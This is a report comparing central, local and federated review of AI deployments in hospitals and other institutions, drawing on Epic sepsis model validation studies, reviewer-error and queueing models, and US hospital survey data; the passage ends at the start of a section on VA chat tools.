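# Centralised versus federated review of AI deployments within large institutions

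## Central, local and federated review, and the four outcomes compared

In a deployment review, an organisation decides whether its staff may use an AI system, for what purpose and on what conditions. The review takes place after the system is built or bought and before anyone relies on it, and usually continues in a lighter form for as long as the system runs. Hospitals, government departments and companies all carry out these reviews, but they disagree about who should do them.

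Under central review, one body decides or advises on AI deployments for the whole institution. Under local review, the site, agency or business unit that will use a system reviews it. Under federated review, local bodies review systems under shared rules, and a central body handles some tasks or cases itself. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, found no clear best practice for organising AI governance work or for where in a company to put it. The report drew on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories.

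Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the usual complaints about fully central and fully local review in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, a joint project of Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH. They argue that a single board becomes a bottleneck and that units left to themselves apply safeguards unevenly. They found uneven safeguards in interviews and documents from LVMH's business units. They did not observe the bottleneck, because LVMH was still building its central checks during the study.

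### One request, from intake to monitoring

Suppose a cardiology clinic, in one of ten hospitals under common ownership, wants a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical note. The process starts with intake, where the clinic writes down what it wants the tool for, which patients it will record, who supplies it and where the recordings go. The tool should also enter the AI inventory, the institution's list of the AI systems it uses, at this point. If a doctor installs a note-writing app privately, the app skips intake and no later step can catch it.

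The next step is to assign a risk tier, such as low or high, which determines how much review a system gets and from whom. The note-writing tool looks low-risk because it doesn't diagnose anything. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission (the main accreditor of US hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), bases its recommended level of monitoring on how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. By these criteria, a documentation tool needs only periodic checks, while a tool that informs clinical decisions needs more frequent ones.

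The low tier can mislead, though. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that drafted notes can leave out relevant negatives (symptoms that the patient said were absent), insert unsupported details or confuse the order of events. The next cardiologist to read such a note will base decisions on it. The tool's category can also change. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on such tools and found that medical-device classification shifts when a product goes from transcribing speech to summarising it. A vendor can add summaries in a routine update, and the clinic may see no reason to file a new request.

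Reviewers then have to assess the tool. They read the supplier's test results, check the privacy and security arrangements, and ideally carry out local validation, which means testing the model on the data and workflow of the site that will use it. For the clinic, that could mean drafting notes for fifty consenting patients and comparing each with the recording. Duke Health, in North Carolina, includes a trial of this sort in its oversight of clinical algorithms. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes this "silent evaluation" phase, in which a model runs on new cases before it goes into live use.

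According to *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, an oversight body should approve the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, a named clinical owner, the measures to monitor, a route for reporting incidents and a procedure for updates. For the note-writing tool, an approval might cover follow-up visits in English, exclude conversations about consent to surgery, and make the lead cardiologist responsible for checking a sample of notes each week.

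Monitoring comes next, because after approval the supplier can change the software, the mix of patients can shift, and the clinic can switch to new microphones. Any of these changes can invalidate the assumptions behind the approval, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that they trigger a reassessment in proportion to their size. This sequence is fairly standard in health care. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review of published frameworks, identified six recurring processes: identifying the need, governing the data, assessing risk, validating the tool, integrating it into work, and maintaining and monitoring it.

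What varies is who acts at each step.

| Step | Central review | Local review | Federated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The clinic applies to the group's AI board | The clinic applies to its own hospital's committee | The clinic applies to its hospital's committee on a form common to the group |
| Risk tier | The board assigns it | The committee assigns it by its own criteria | The committee assigns it by shared criteria and sends high-risk cases to the centre |
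| Assessment | The board examines the supplier's evidence and whatever the clinic sends | The committee examines the supplier's evidence and tests the tool in the clinic | A central team examines the supplier's evidence once; the hospital tests the tool in the clinic |
| Decision | The board | The committee | The committee for low-risk cases, the central body for high-risk ones |
| Monitoring | The board collects results from every site | The clinic and the committee watch their own results | The clinic watches its results and reports problems to the centre, which warns the other hospitals |

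Real schemes rarely match a column exactly. A central board still depends on the clinic for local facts, and a local committee often relies on someone else's assessment.

### Permission or advice, tool or use

Central AI boards differ in whether their refusal stops a deployment. At Duke it does. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes Duke's review checkpoints as stop points, and reports that the scheme covered 52 models when Duke's team published its account. Advisory review leaves the decision with the department, so its effect depends on how often the adviser finds the problem and how often the department listens. If a central team spots nine flawed tools in ten, and departments follow its advice four times in five, 28 of every 100 flawed tools still go live. An adviser may make up some of that shortfall because departments have less to lose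 by being candid about their problems, but the arithmetic is still a reason to ask what happens after a "central review" objects.

Reviewers can also differ in whether they are judging a tool or a particular use of it. Reviewers of a transcription tool check whether it transcribes accurately and stores recordings safely, while reviewers of its use check whether a particular clinic can rely on it for a given purpose, with that clinic's patients and time per appointment. English health-care standards make this division explicit. According to Atiku, DCB0129 covers the supplier's safety evidence and DCB0160 covers the clinical safety documentation of the organisation that deploys the product. A central body can review a tool once for everybody, but a use has to be reviewed where it happens, or at least with information from there.

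In the official documents that Atiku read, the main safeguard for a drafted note is that a clinician checks it before signing. Atiku argues that safety cases and vendor checks reduce uncertainty about the product but do not define the support a clinician would need during a consultation to notice an invented or missing detail. An organisation can therefore complete both and still leave that support undefined, and a review of the tool alone would miss the omission. Atiku did not test any product or observe any clinic, so the paper is evidence of a gap in the rules, not of harm to patients.

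### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Speed is the time from a complete request to a decision and, as a separate measure, the time to first use. Both measures need a rule for counting days when the reviewer is waiting for the applicant. Without one, a body that returns half its forms as incomplete looks fast. Reports should include the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, because those delays tempt departments to go ahead without approval.

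Consistency means that similar requests receive similar decisions and conditions. An institution can measure it by giving the same files to two reviewers who do not confer and counting how often they agree, or by comparing its sites' decisions on the same product. Some disagreement is legitimate. If one hospital refuses the note-writing tool because many of its patients need interpreters and another accepts it, both may be right. A high score also does not prove that the decisions are good, because a board that approved every request would be perfectly consistent.

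Knowledge of local context is harder to measure. Local context means the facts about a site's people, staff, resources and laws that could change a reviewer's decision. An institution can track the share of reviews in which such a fact changed the verdict or the conditions attached to it, and the number of such facts that surface only after launch. The share alone is ambiguous, because a low figure could mean that the sites are similar or that nobody asked about local context.

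A missed risk is a serious problem that review should have found before deployment but did not, or one that never reached review. The two kinds need separate counts. The institution can look for problems that never reached review by comparing its AI inventory with purchase records and network logs. To find those that review missed, it has to work backwards from failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a method for hospitals, modelled on the meetings where doctors discuss cases that ended badly. A standing group, independent of the developers and vendors, would write up each AI failure with a classification, a corrective action and a named owner. If each write-up also recorded whether the original review could have found the fault, the institution could use them to measure missed risks.

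Incident counts are a flawed measure because they rise when reporting improves. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend confidential, voluntary reporting of AI-related safety events to an independent organisation, which should reveal more events and would make participating hospitals look worse in a comparison of raw counts. A cleaner test is to plant known flaws in sample applications and measure the share that pass review. The following example assumes an error rate of this kind.

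### An illustrative model of two reviewers

The percentages here are invented to show how the arrangements behave. Some flaws are general, such as when the tool drops the word "no" from lists of symptoms at every site. Others are specific to a site, such as when the tool works badly with an accent common in one town or writes its text into the wrong field of one hospital's record system. A central reviewer, who has specialists and sees many products, misses 10% of general flaws but 60% of site-specific ones. A local reviewer misses 40% of general flaws and 20% of site-specific ones. Each reviewer wrongly stops 10% of sound tools.

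| Who has to approve | Chance that a general flaw gets through | Chance that a site-specific flaw gets through | Chance of stopping a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reviewer alone | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Local reviewer alone | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Both, with independent errors | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Both, with errors that coincide | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Either one, with independent errors | 46% | 68% | 1% |

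If both must approve and their errors are independent, a flaw gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rates multiply to give 4% (0.10 × 0.40) and 12% (0.60 × 0.20). But either can wrongly refuse a sound tool, which raises the rate of wrong refusals in the last column to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

That result depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one misses, and the pair misses 10% of general flaws, the same as the central reviewer alone. This is the likely result of duplicate review, in which a local body repeats the central body's assessment. Two committees that rely on the same vendor brochure will tend to make the same mistakes. Having both reviewers still helps an institution that does not know which kind of flaw it faces, because each is better at catching one kind,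 but the institution could get the same benefit by assigning each reviewer the kind it catches better. To add more than that, the second reviewer needs different evidence, and local validation is the obvious source.

### Approval in series and in parallel

No institution is likely to write down the rule in the table's last row, but it can arise when a department refused by one body gets approval from another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares the two rules in general terms, using investment projects instead of AI tools. It starts from the premise that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and that the arrangement of the judges determines how those mistakes combine.

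*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985, the working-paper version) sets out the model in full. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it, so the screens are in series. In a "polyarchy", two firms judge projects separately. A project that one firm rejects goes to the other, and one acceptance is enough, so the screens are in parallel. If each screen passes a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is positive for good and bad projects alike. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

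Requiring one approval and requiring two lead to different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, so the better rule depends on the projects that split them. If those projects are worth deploying on average, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, the rule should require two. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90% of sound tools and 40% of flawed ones, and 80 of every 100 requests are sound. They will then split on 14.4 sound tools (18% of 80) and 9.6 flawed ones (48% of 20). Requiring both approvals is better if a flawed deployment does more than one and a half times as much harm as a sound one does good. That is surely true of a tool that suggests drug doses but may not be true of one that books meeting rooms, which is a reason to sort requests by risk before deciding how many people must approve them.

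The comparison so far assumes that reviewers behave the same way in every arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz then let them choose how strict to be, and in their main case reviewers in series screen less strictly than reviewers in parallel, because the lower bureau knows its approvals will be checked and the higher bureau sees only proposals that have already passed one review. This is sensible in their model, where the bureaus set their standards to suit the whole system, but real committees may just become less careful. If the central reviewer in the earlier example starts to miss 20% of general flaws and the local one 50%, the pair misses 10%, which is no better than the central reviewer working carefully alone.

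The change in behaviour can reverse the ranking. With fixed standards, a poorer mix of projects counts against the parallel arrangement. But in one worked case with adjustable standards, Sah and Stiglitz found that the parallel arrangement did better when good projects were in the minority, because stricter screening kept out bad projects while refused projects still had a second chance. Their paper does not support a general verdict for or against central approval.

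Some of Sah and Stiglitz's remarks about information apply directly to AI review. A firm in the parallel system cannot tell which of its projects the other firm has refused unless somebody labels them, and labelling costs money. Similarly, a hospital cannot tell that a sister hospital has turned down a tool if their group keeps no common record. Sah and Stiglitz also show that letting either party veto a project has the same results as requiring both to approve it, except that the two rules require different messages. A veto works only if the others hear of it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) covers committees, the form that most AI review bodies take.

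The 1985 model assumes that a project is worth the same whichever firm takes it on, and this assumption does not carry over to AI deployments. It means that projects have no site-specific flaws and that a second opinion differs from the first only by chance. The model therefore leaves out the strongest reason for involving a local reviewer in AI, which is that the same tool can be good in one clinic and bad in another.

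### One tool at ten sites

Suppose all ten hospitals want the note-writing tool, and it has a general flaw. A central reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, which would expose all ten hospitals. Under local review, each hospital has a 40% chance of missing it, so on average four hospitals go live with the flaw, compared with one under central review. But if the ten local reviews are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand.

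So at least one local reviewer has almost certainly found the flaw, yet four hospitals are using the tool anyway. A finding protects the other hospitals only if someone passes it on in time. If every hospital waited to use the tool until all ten had reported, exposure to the flaw would almost disappear. Organisations do not coordinate like this by default. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that business units might deal with an incident without telling the wider organisation, that there was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and that units shared lessons inconsistently if at all.

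Sites can share a finding without letting it stop the tool everywhere. Each local reviewer wrongly stops 10% of sound tools, so the chance that at least one of ten objects to a sound tool is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. If every site could veto a tool for all the others, the group would block most of the tools it should approve. It makes more sense for one site's objection to prompt a central team or the other sites to re-examine the particular fault reported.

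The figure of one in ten thousand also holds only if the reviews are independent. Suppose that in one case out of ten the supplier's documents omit the only test result that would reveal the flaw, and that all ten committees rely on those documents. The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then at least 10%, which is a thousand times higher and no better than the central reviewer's record.

### Queues

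Review speed depends on how an institution arranges its reviewers as well as on how many it has. In a simple queueing model, requests arrive at random, review times vary at random around an average, and reviewers take cases in order. The average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is then 1 divided by the gap between weekly capacity and weekly arrivals. A central team that can do 10 reviews a week and receives 9 takes 1/(10 − 9), or 1 week. If the same total capacity and workload are split among ten separate reviewers, each able to do 1 review a week and receiving 0.9, each takes 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 weeks. The separate reviewers are slower because one can sit idle while another has a backlog.

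That comparison assumes a central team that works together on each case and finishes it ten times as fast as one reviewer would. If its ten members work separately, at one case a week each, but draw from a common queue, the average turnaround is about 1.7 weeks. Most of the gain therefore comes from sharing the queue, which a federated system could also do by letting hospitals lend each other reviewers.

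A shared queue is fast only while the central team has spare capacity. If arrivals rise from 9 a week to 9.8, an increase of 9%, the average time goes from 1 week to 5. Critics of central boards have this bottleneck in mind, and it can appear quite suddenly in an institution where every department has started asking for AI tools. Risk tiers are one remedy. If they divert half of the original 9 requests, the central team receives 4.5 a week and the average time is about 1.3 days.

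The diverted requests still need review. If the ten local reviewers take them, each gets 0.45 a week and needs about 1.8 weeks per request, and the institution now pays for two sets of reviewers. If nobody takes them, the institution saves time only by leaving them unreviewed. Sending every request through both stages is slowest, taking 1 week at the centre and then 10 at the site, or 11 in total. The formula also omits the wait for scheduled meetings, which averages about two weeks for a board that meets once a month.

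Central review also takes less work when many sites want the same product. If ten hospitals ask for the same note-writing tool, a central team does one assessment instead of the ten that local review would require. This advantage shrinks if the central team has to study ten clinics before approving the tool.

### The comparison with research ethics

Few measurements of these outcomes exist for AI, and the best-measured comparison comes from research ethics. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it starts. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* (Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) recounts how US institutions built up thousands of local IRBs over some forty years, so that a trial at fifty hospitals could face fifty reviews of the same plan. Several countries have since moved towards one main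 review per study, in the United States by federal rule. Because applications and approvals carry dates, researchers could compare the time and cost of the two arrangements, although Hahn and colleagues still found little published data on the change in 2019. Safety was also in dispute. Hahn and colleagues cite a 2010 editorial by Jerry Menikoff, who suggested that when many boards review one study, responsibility becomes so diffuse that participants may face undue risk, much like the slackening that Sah and Stiglitz derived. AI review differs in three ways that affect what this evidence can show. First, the hospitals in a trial are often separate legal entities, so one that accepts another's IRB review in place of its own needs a contract, called a reliance agreement, to divide the duties, whereas a hospital group or a ministry can instruct its own units. Second, a trial follows a written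 protocol, and changes to it ordinarily go back to the board, while a vendor can update a note-writing tool overnight. Third, the law obliges researchers to go to an IRB, whereas much AI review rests on an institution's own policy or on voluntary guidance such as that of Joint Commission and CHAI, so a department that skips it may break no law and leave no record.

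## Hospitals: one approval for a clinical model or a test at every site

Hospitals have used predictive models for longer than they have used AI to write notes, and researchers have tested some of these models at many sites. A predictive model uses a patient's record to score the risk of an event such as readmission or the onset of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. One vendor may supply the same model to hundreds of hospitals, so a single competent test would save a lot of work if the result held at every hospital.

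### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Differences in patients, clinical practice and data quality all limit how well a sepsis model transfers from one hospital to another, according to the review *Transforming sepsis management*. The mix of patients alone can have a large effect. For example, a hypothetical model might catch 60% of the patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flag 6% of those who don't. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, about 43% of the patients it flags would have the condition. In a hospital where only 1% do, the figure for the same model would be about 9%.

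Coding matters because hospitals record the same events differently. If a developer uses billing codes to identify past sepsis cases, the model partly learns how its training hospitals billed. Equipment matters too. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model whose current version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count result. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals differ in how quickly they can run this test.

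Each hospital also has to choose an alert threshold, the score at which the software alerts staff. A low threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The best setting depends on staffing, because a ward with a spare nurse can check alerts that a busier ward would have to ignore.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who does not. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

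The best-known outside test grew out of one hospital system's own oversight. The University of Michigan's health system had asked Karandeep Singh, a doctor and informatics researcher, to chair its committee on machine learning. According to Healthcare Innovation, citing an account in *Wired*, this work made him curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed.

Singh and his colleagues published their results in 2021. They examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those federal health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

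The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged about 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the chance that an alert was right at 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most, but they were only 7% of all sepsis cases.

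Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definitions, not to a miscalculation. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and had dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. Another Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, measured the effect of timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

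These flaws were general, so any reviewer with patient records and a sound definition of sepsis could have found them. One such review before 2018 might have spared hundreds of hospitals these problems. The Michigan studies therefore support one rigorous independent test more than a test at every site.

The argument for testing at every site comes from research on nine networked hospitals. The researchers used the same method at each hospital, so differences in definition could not explain differences in the results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis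 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, at a hospital where 12% of patients developed sepsis, to 0.72, at one where 4% did. Approving the model across the network on its average performance would have included a hospital where its scores were barely better than chance.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before Singh's team published, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also said that customers could already tailor the old model to their own practice. With the new version, each health system can also retrain the model on data from its own past patients.

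Wong and colleagues tested this second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. The table gives results for each system, with the threshold set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
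| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if a central body had imposed Emory's alert threshold of 37 on all four systems, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Imposing Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory more false alarms. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

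All four systems had retrained the model, so the study does not show how it performs without retraining. The study also did not measure deaths. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Local validation, step by step

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system with nine hospitals, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The hospitals range from large academic centres to two critical access hospitals, the federal category for very small, remote hospitals.

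The team first mapped each input the model expects, such as a laboratory value or a nursing assessment, to the field where the local record system stores it. A wrong match can make the model's scores wrong without producing an error message. They then trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023.

The model then ran silently from March to August 2024 on 198,494 new encounters. It produced a score every 15 minutes, which the record system stored without showing it to clinicians. Silent running matters because alerts change what doctors do. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders, the model can seem to have predicted a case that met the definition partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues, whose four systems were already using the model, acknowledged this risk in their results.

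The team then defined sepsis in three established ways and read 35 patient records to check that their database queries identified cases correctly. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition. The choice of definition changed the AUROC almost as much as the choice of hospital had in the four-system study, so a reviewer comparing results from two sites first has to check which definition each one used.

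They also asked whether the model detected sepsis before doctors suspected it. By the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they begin to suspect sepsis.

A hospital choosing a threshold weighs the cases caught against the work created for staff. At a score of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and wrongly flagged 19% of other patients, so staff would need to assess 8.7 patients to find one case. Dutta and colleagues also reported results by patient group, hospital type and ward. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. An intensive care unit and an emergency department in the same building might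 reasonably reach different decisions about the tool.

Finally, they recalculated the results for each week to check for drift, a change in performance over time. They found none, but the run lasted less than six months, which is too short to show whether performance would hold for several years. A silent run also cannot show whether nurses will respond to alerts, which requires a live pilot.

One team did this work and trained one model for all nine hospitals. This counts as central review under the definitions used here, though the evidence came from the places where the tool would run.

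### Central committees and divisional assessment

Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, describes its model as centralised. A steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on automation manage every AI tool in the network. Each proposed use, whether the tool is bought or built in-house, must pass a structured evaluation of its clinical impact, risk to patients, privacy and fit with the network's priorities. Duke Health also puts every clinical algorithm through a single process, which includes stop points and a silent evaluation.

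The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) has a university-wide AI committee, but its divisions assess vendors instead of a central group. They use a common framework, which includes questions about how a vendor handles data. Joseph Sanford, the chief clinical informatics officer, explained why in TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*. He said that checking a clinical decision tool for bias is a very different job from checking a billing tool for bias or for reproducible results.

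Sanford's argument is more about expertise than geography. The billing division knows what a billing error looks like, and a central committee may not. The argument does not address the problem found in the nine-hospital study, where the same clinical tool worked at one site and hardly worked at another. A division that runs a tool in several hospitals would still have to test it in each.

Sanford calls the university-wide committee a think tank. It meets quarterly, with extra meetings when needed, and the groups below it meet as often as weekly. If every request had to wait for a quarterly meeting, the average delay would be about six weeks, so leaving assessment to the divisions probably saves time. Neither Hackensack Meridian's description nor Sanford's interview gives the number of reviews or how long they take, so a direct comparison of speed isn't possible. Duke's count of 52 models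 doesn't show how quickly they were reviewed.

Many health systems mix the two approaches. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on a working group of six US systems and on interviews with others. Smaller systems, and those with less AI expertise, generally centralised their assessments, while very large ones varied. Some had a central team make detailed recommendations and left the decision to the sites. Others centralised legal and privacy review but left performance and clinical integration to local reviewers, which comes close to assigning each kind of flaw to the reviewers better placed to catch it.

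The inventory is a strong candidate for central control in any of these arrangements. In 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospital chief executives for a list of the commercial decision tools they used and a contact responsible for checking each one for unequal effects. A hospital whose departments bought tools separately would have struggled to answer. Parker and colleagues found that health systems tried to catch unreported tools through their purchasing and IT offices but still missed some. Updates that added AI to software already in use were especially hard to spot.

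### How many hospitals test models on their own data

The most recent national figures on local testing come from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published the results in September 2025. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had done so for bias. 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, both up from 2023.

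| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
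| Customer of another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a system mattered much more than size. The largest and smallest hospitals were 9 percentage points apart on accuracy, while system members and independent hospitals were 35 points apart. The second gap had widened from 22 points in 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%.

The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a system member could answer yes if head office had tested the model at a different hospital. The 76% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hospitals where models were tested on site, and the true share could be much lower. The figures are also self-reported, about half of the hospitals responded, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether they had tested for accuracy.

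Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds named a dedicated AI committee, and 60% named the heads of divisions or departments. The survey cannot show whether this leads to several independent checks or to each party assuming that another has done the work.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate reported for 2024. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, at 73% of hospitals. The paper covers adoption and suppliers but not rates of local testing, and the 2024 questions on testing concerned only predictive models.

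### The case for repeated testing, and what small hospitals can do

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, including its models for readmission and for patients who deteriorate on the ward. The performance of every model they could compare across several studies varied widely between sites, and they concluded that hospitals should validate the tools locally before using them. The reason to repeat the test is the same as the reason to monitor a model after approval, which is that the patients, equipment and software may have changed since a test done three years ago.

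The main objection to testing at every site is that small hospitals lack the staff and money. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals, whose budgets are also smaller. Parker and colleagues found that some health systems had governance teams of one to three people, who sometimes concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, legal compliance and technical fit. The teams judged local performance from informal pilots or after launch. Such a team could easily have accepted Epic's original figures.

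Small hospitals also have too few cases for a precise test, which more money would not fix. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. If one of them had 51 and the model detected 82% of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. If the hospital repeated the test on another 51 cases, the two results would have to differ by about 15 points before it could be reasonably confident that the model's performance had changed. Testing for bias would be harder still, because each group of patients would contain very few cases.

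One response is a shared testing laboratory, which holds data from many hospitals, tests a vendor's model on them and makes the results available to hospitals that could not run the test. Parker and colleagues cite an early example, Dandelion Health, which used a grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation to offer free validation of certain types of health AI. They also suggest that government could fund centres of excellence to train governance teams and advise poorer health systems. They describe another proposal for a public registry of AI tools, linked to individual health systems' assessments, which would let one hospital's finding reach the others.

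A laboratory with enough data and a sound definition of sepsis would probably have found the faults in Epic's first model. It could also report results by type of hospital, so that a rural hospital with little sepsis could look up results from similar hospitals. This would probably be informative, because in the nine-hospital study the sepsis rate and the mix of patients partly predicted how well the model worked. The researchers also thought such models might be most useful where patients are less severely ill, which is mildly encouraging for small hospitals.

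But a laboratory cannot know how long a hospital takes to return a blood count, whether its IT staff have mapped the inputs correctly, or how many nurses are on duty at night. The hospital has to check these things itself, though it doesn't need a data science team or hundreds of sepsis cases. It could run the model silently for a month, count the alerts on each shift and compare a sample of the model's inputs with the patients' charts. Vendors could make this easier. Parker and colleagues mention one company that planned to supply kits for local tuning and testing, but they also note that developers are not impartial judges of their own products.

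### What the Joint Commission and CHAI leave to each hospital

The guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI issued in September 2025 leaves much of this to each hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements, among them governance structures, data security and ongoing quality checks. According to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers, the guidance calls for hospitals to write policies on local validation, monitoring and use, but keeps its recommendations general so that organisations at any stage of AI adoption can adapt them. A large academic centre could therefore test a model in a six-month silent run while a rural hospital did a much lighter check, and both would be following the guidance.

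Hospitals are free to ignore the guidance, but it could have wide influence. When the Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership, it said the work was meant to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification in the responsible use of AI. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that its standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validating safety performance, and transparency and training. They align with CHAI's published governance playbooks. Two months later, UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, still found significant gaps in validation and in hospitals' testing environments. Certification is voluntary, and the hospitals that apply first may well be those that already test their models.

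## The US Department of Veterans Affairs and its AI chat tools

A general-purpose chat tool, unlike a sepsis model, has no fixed use, so staff can start using it for clinical work without requesting a new product. This happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has more than 400,000 staff and provides health care to veterans through its Veterans Health Administration (VHA). In 2026 the department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported that clinical staff were using two chat tools without the safeguards that VA applied to a similar product.

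### Who could approve what in 2025

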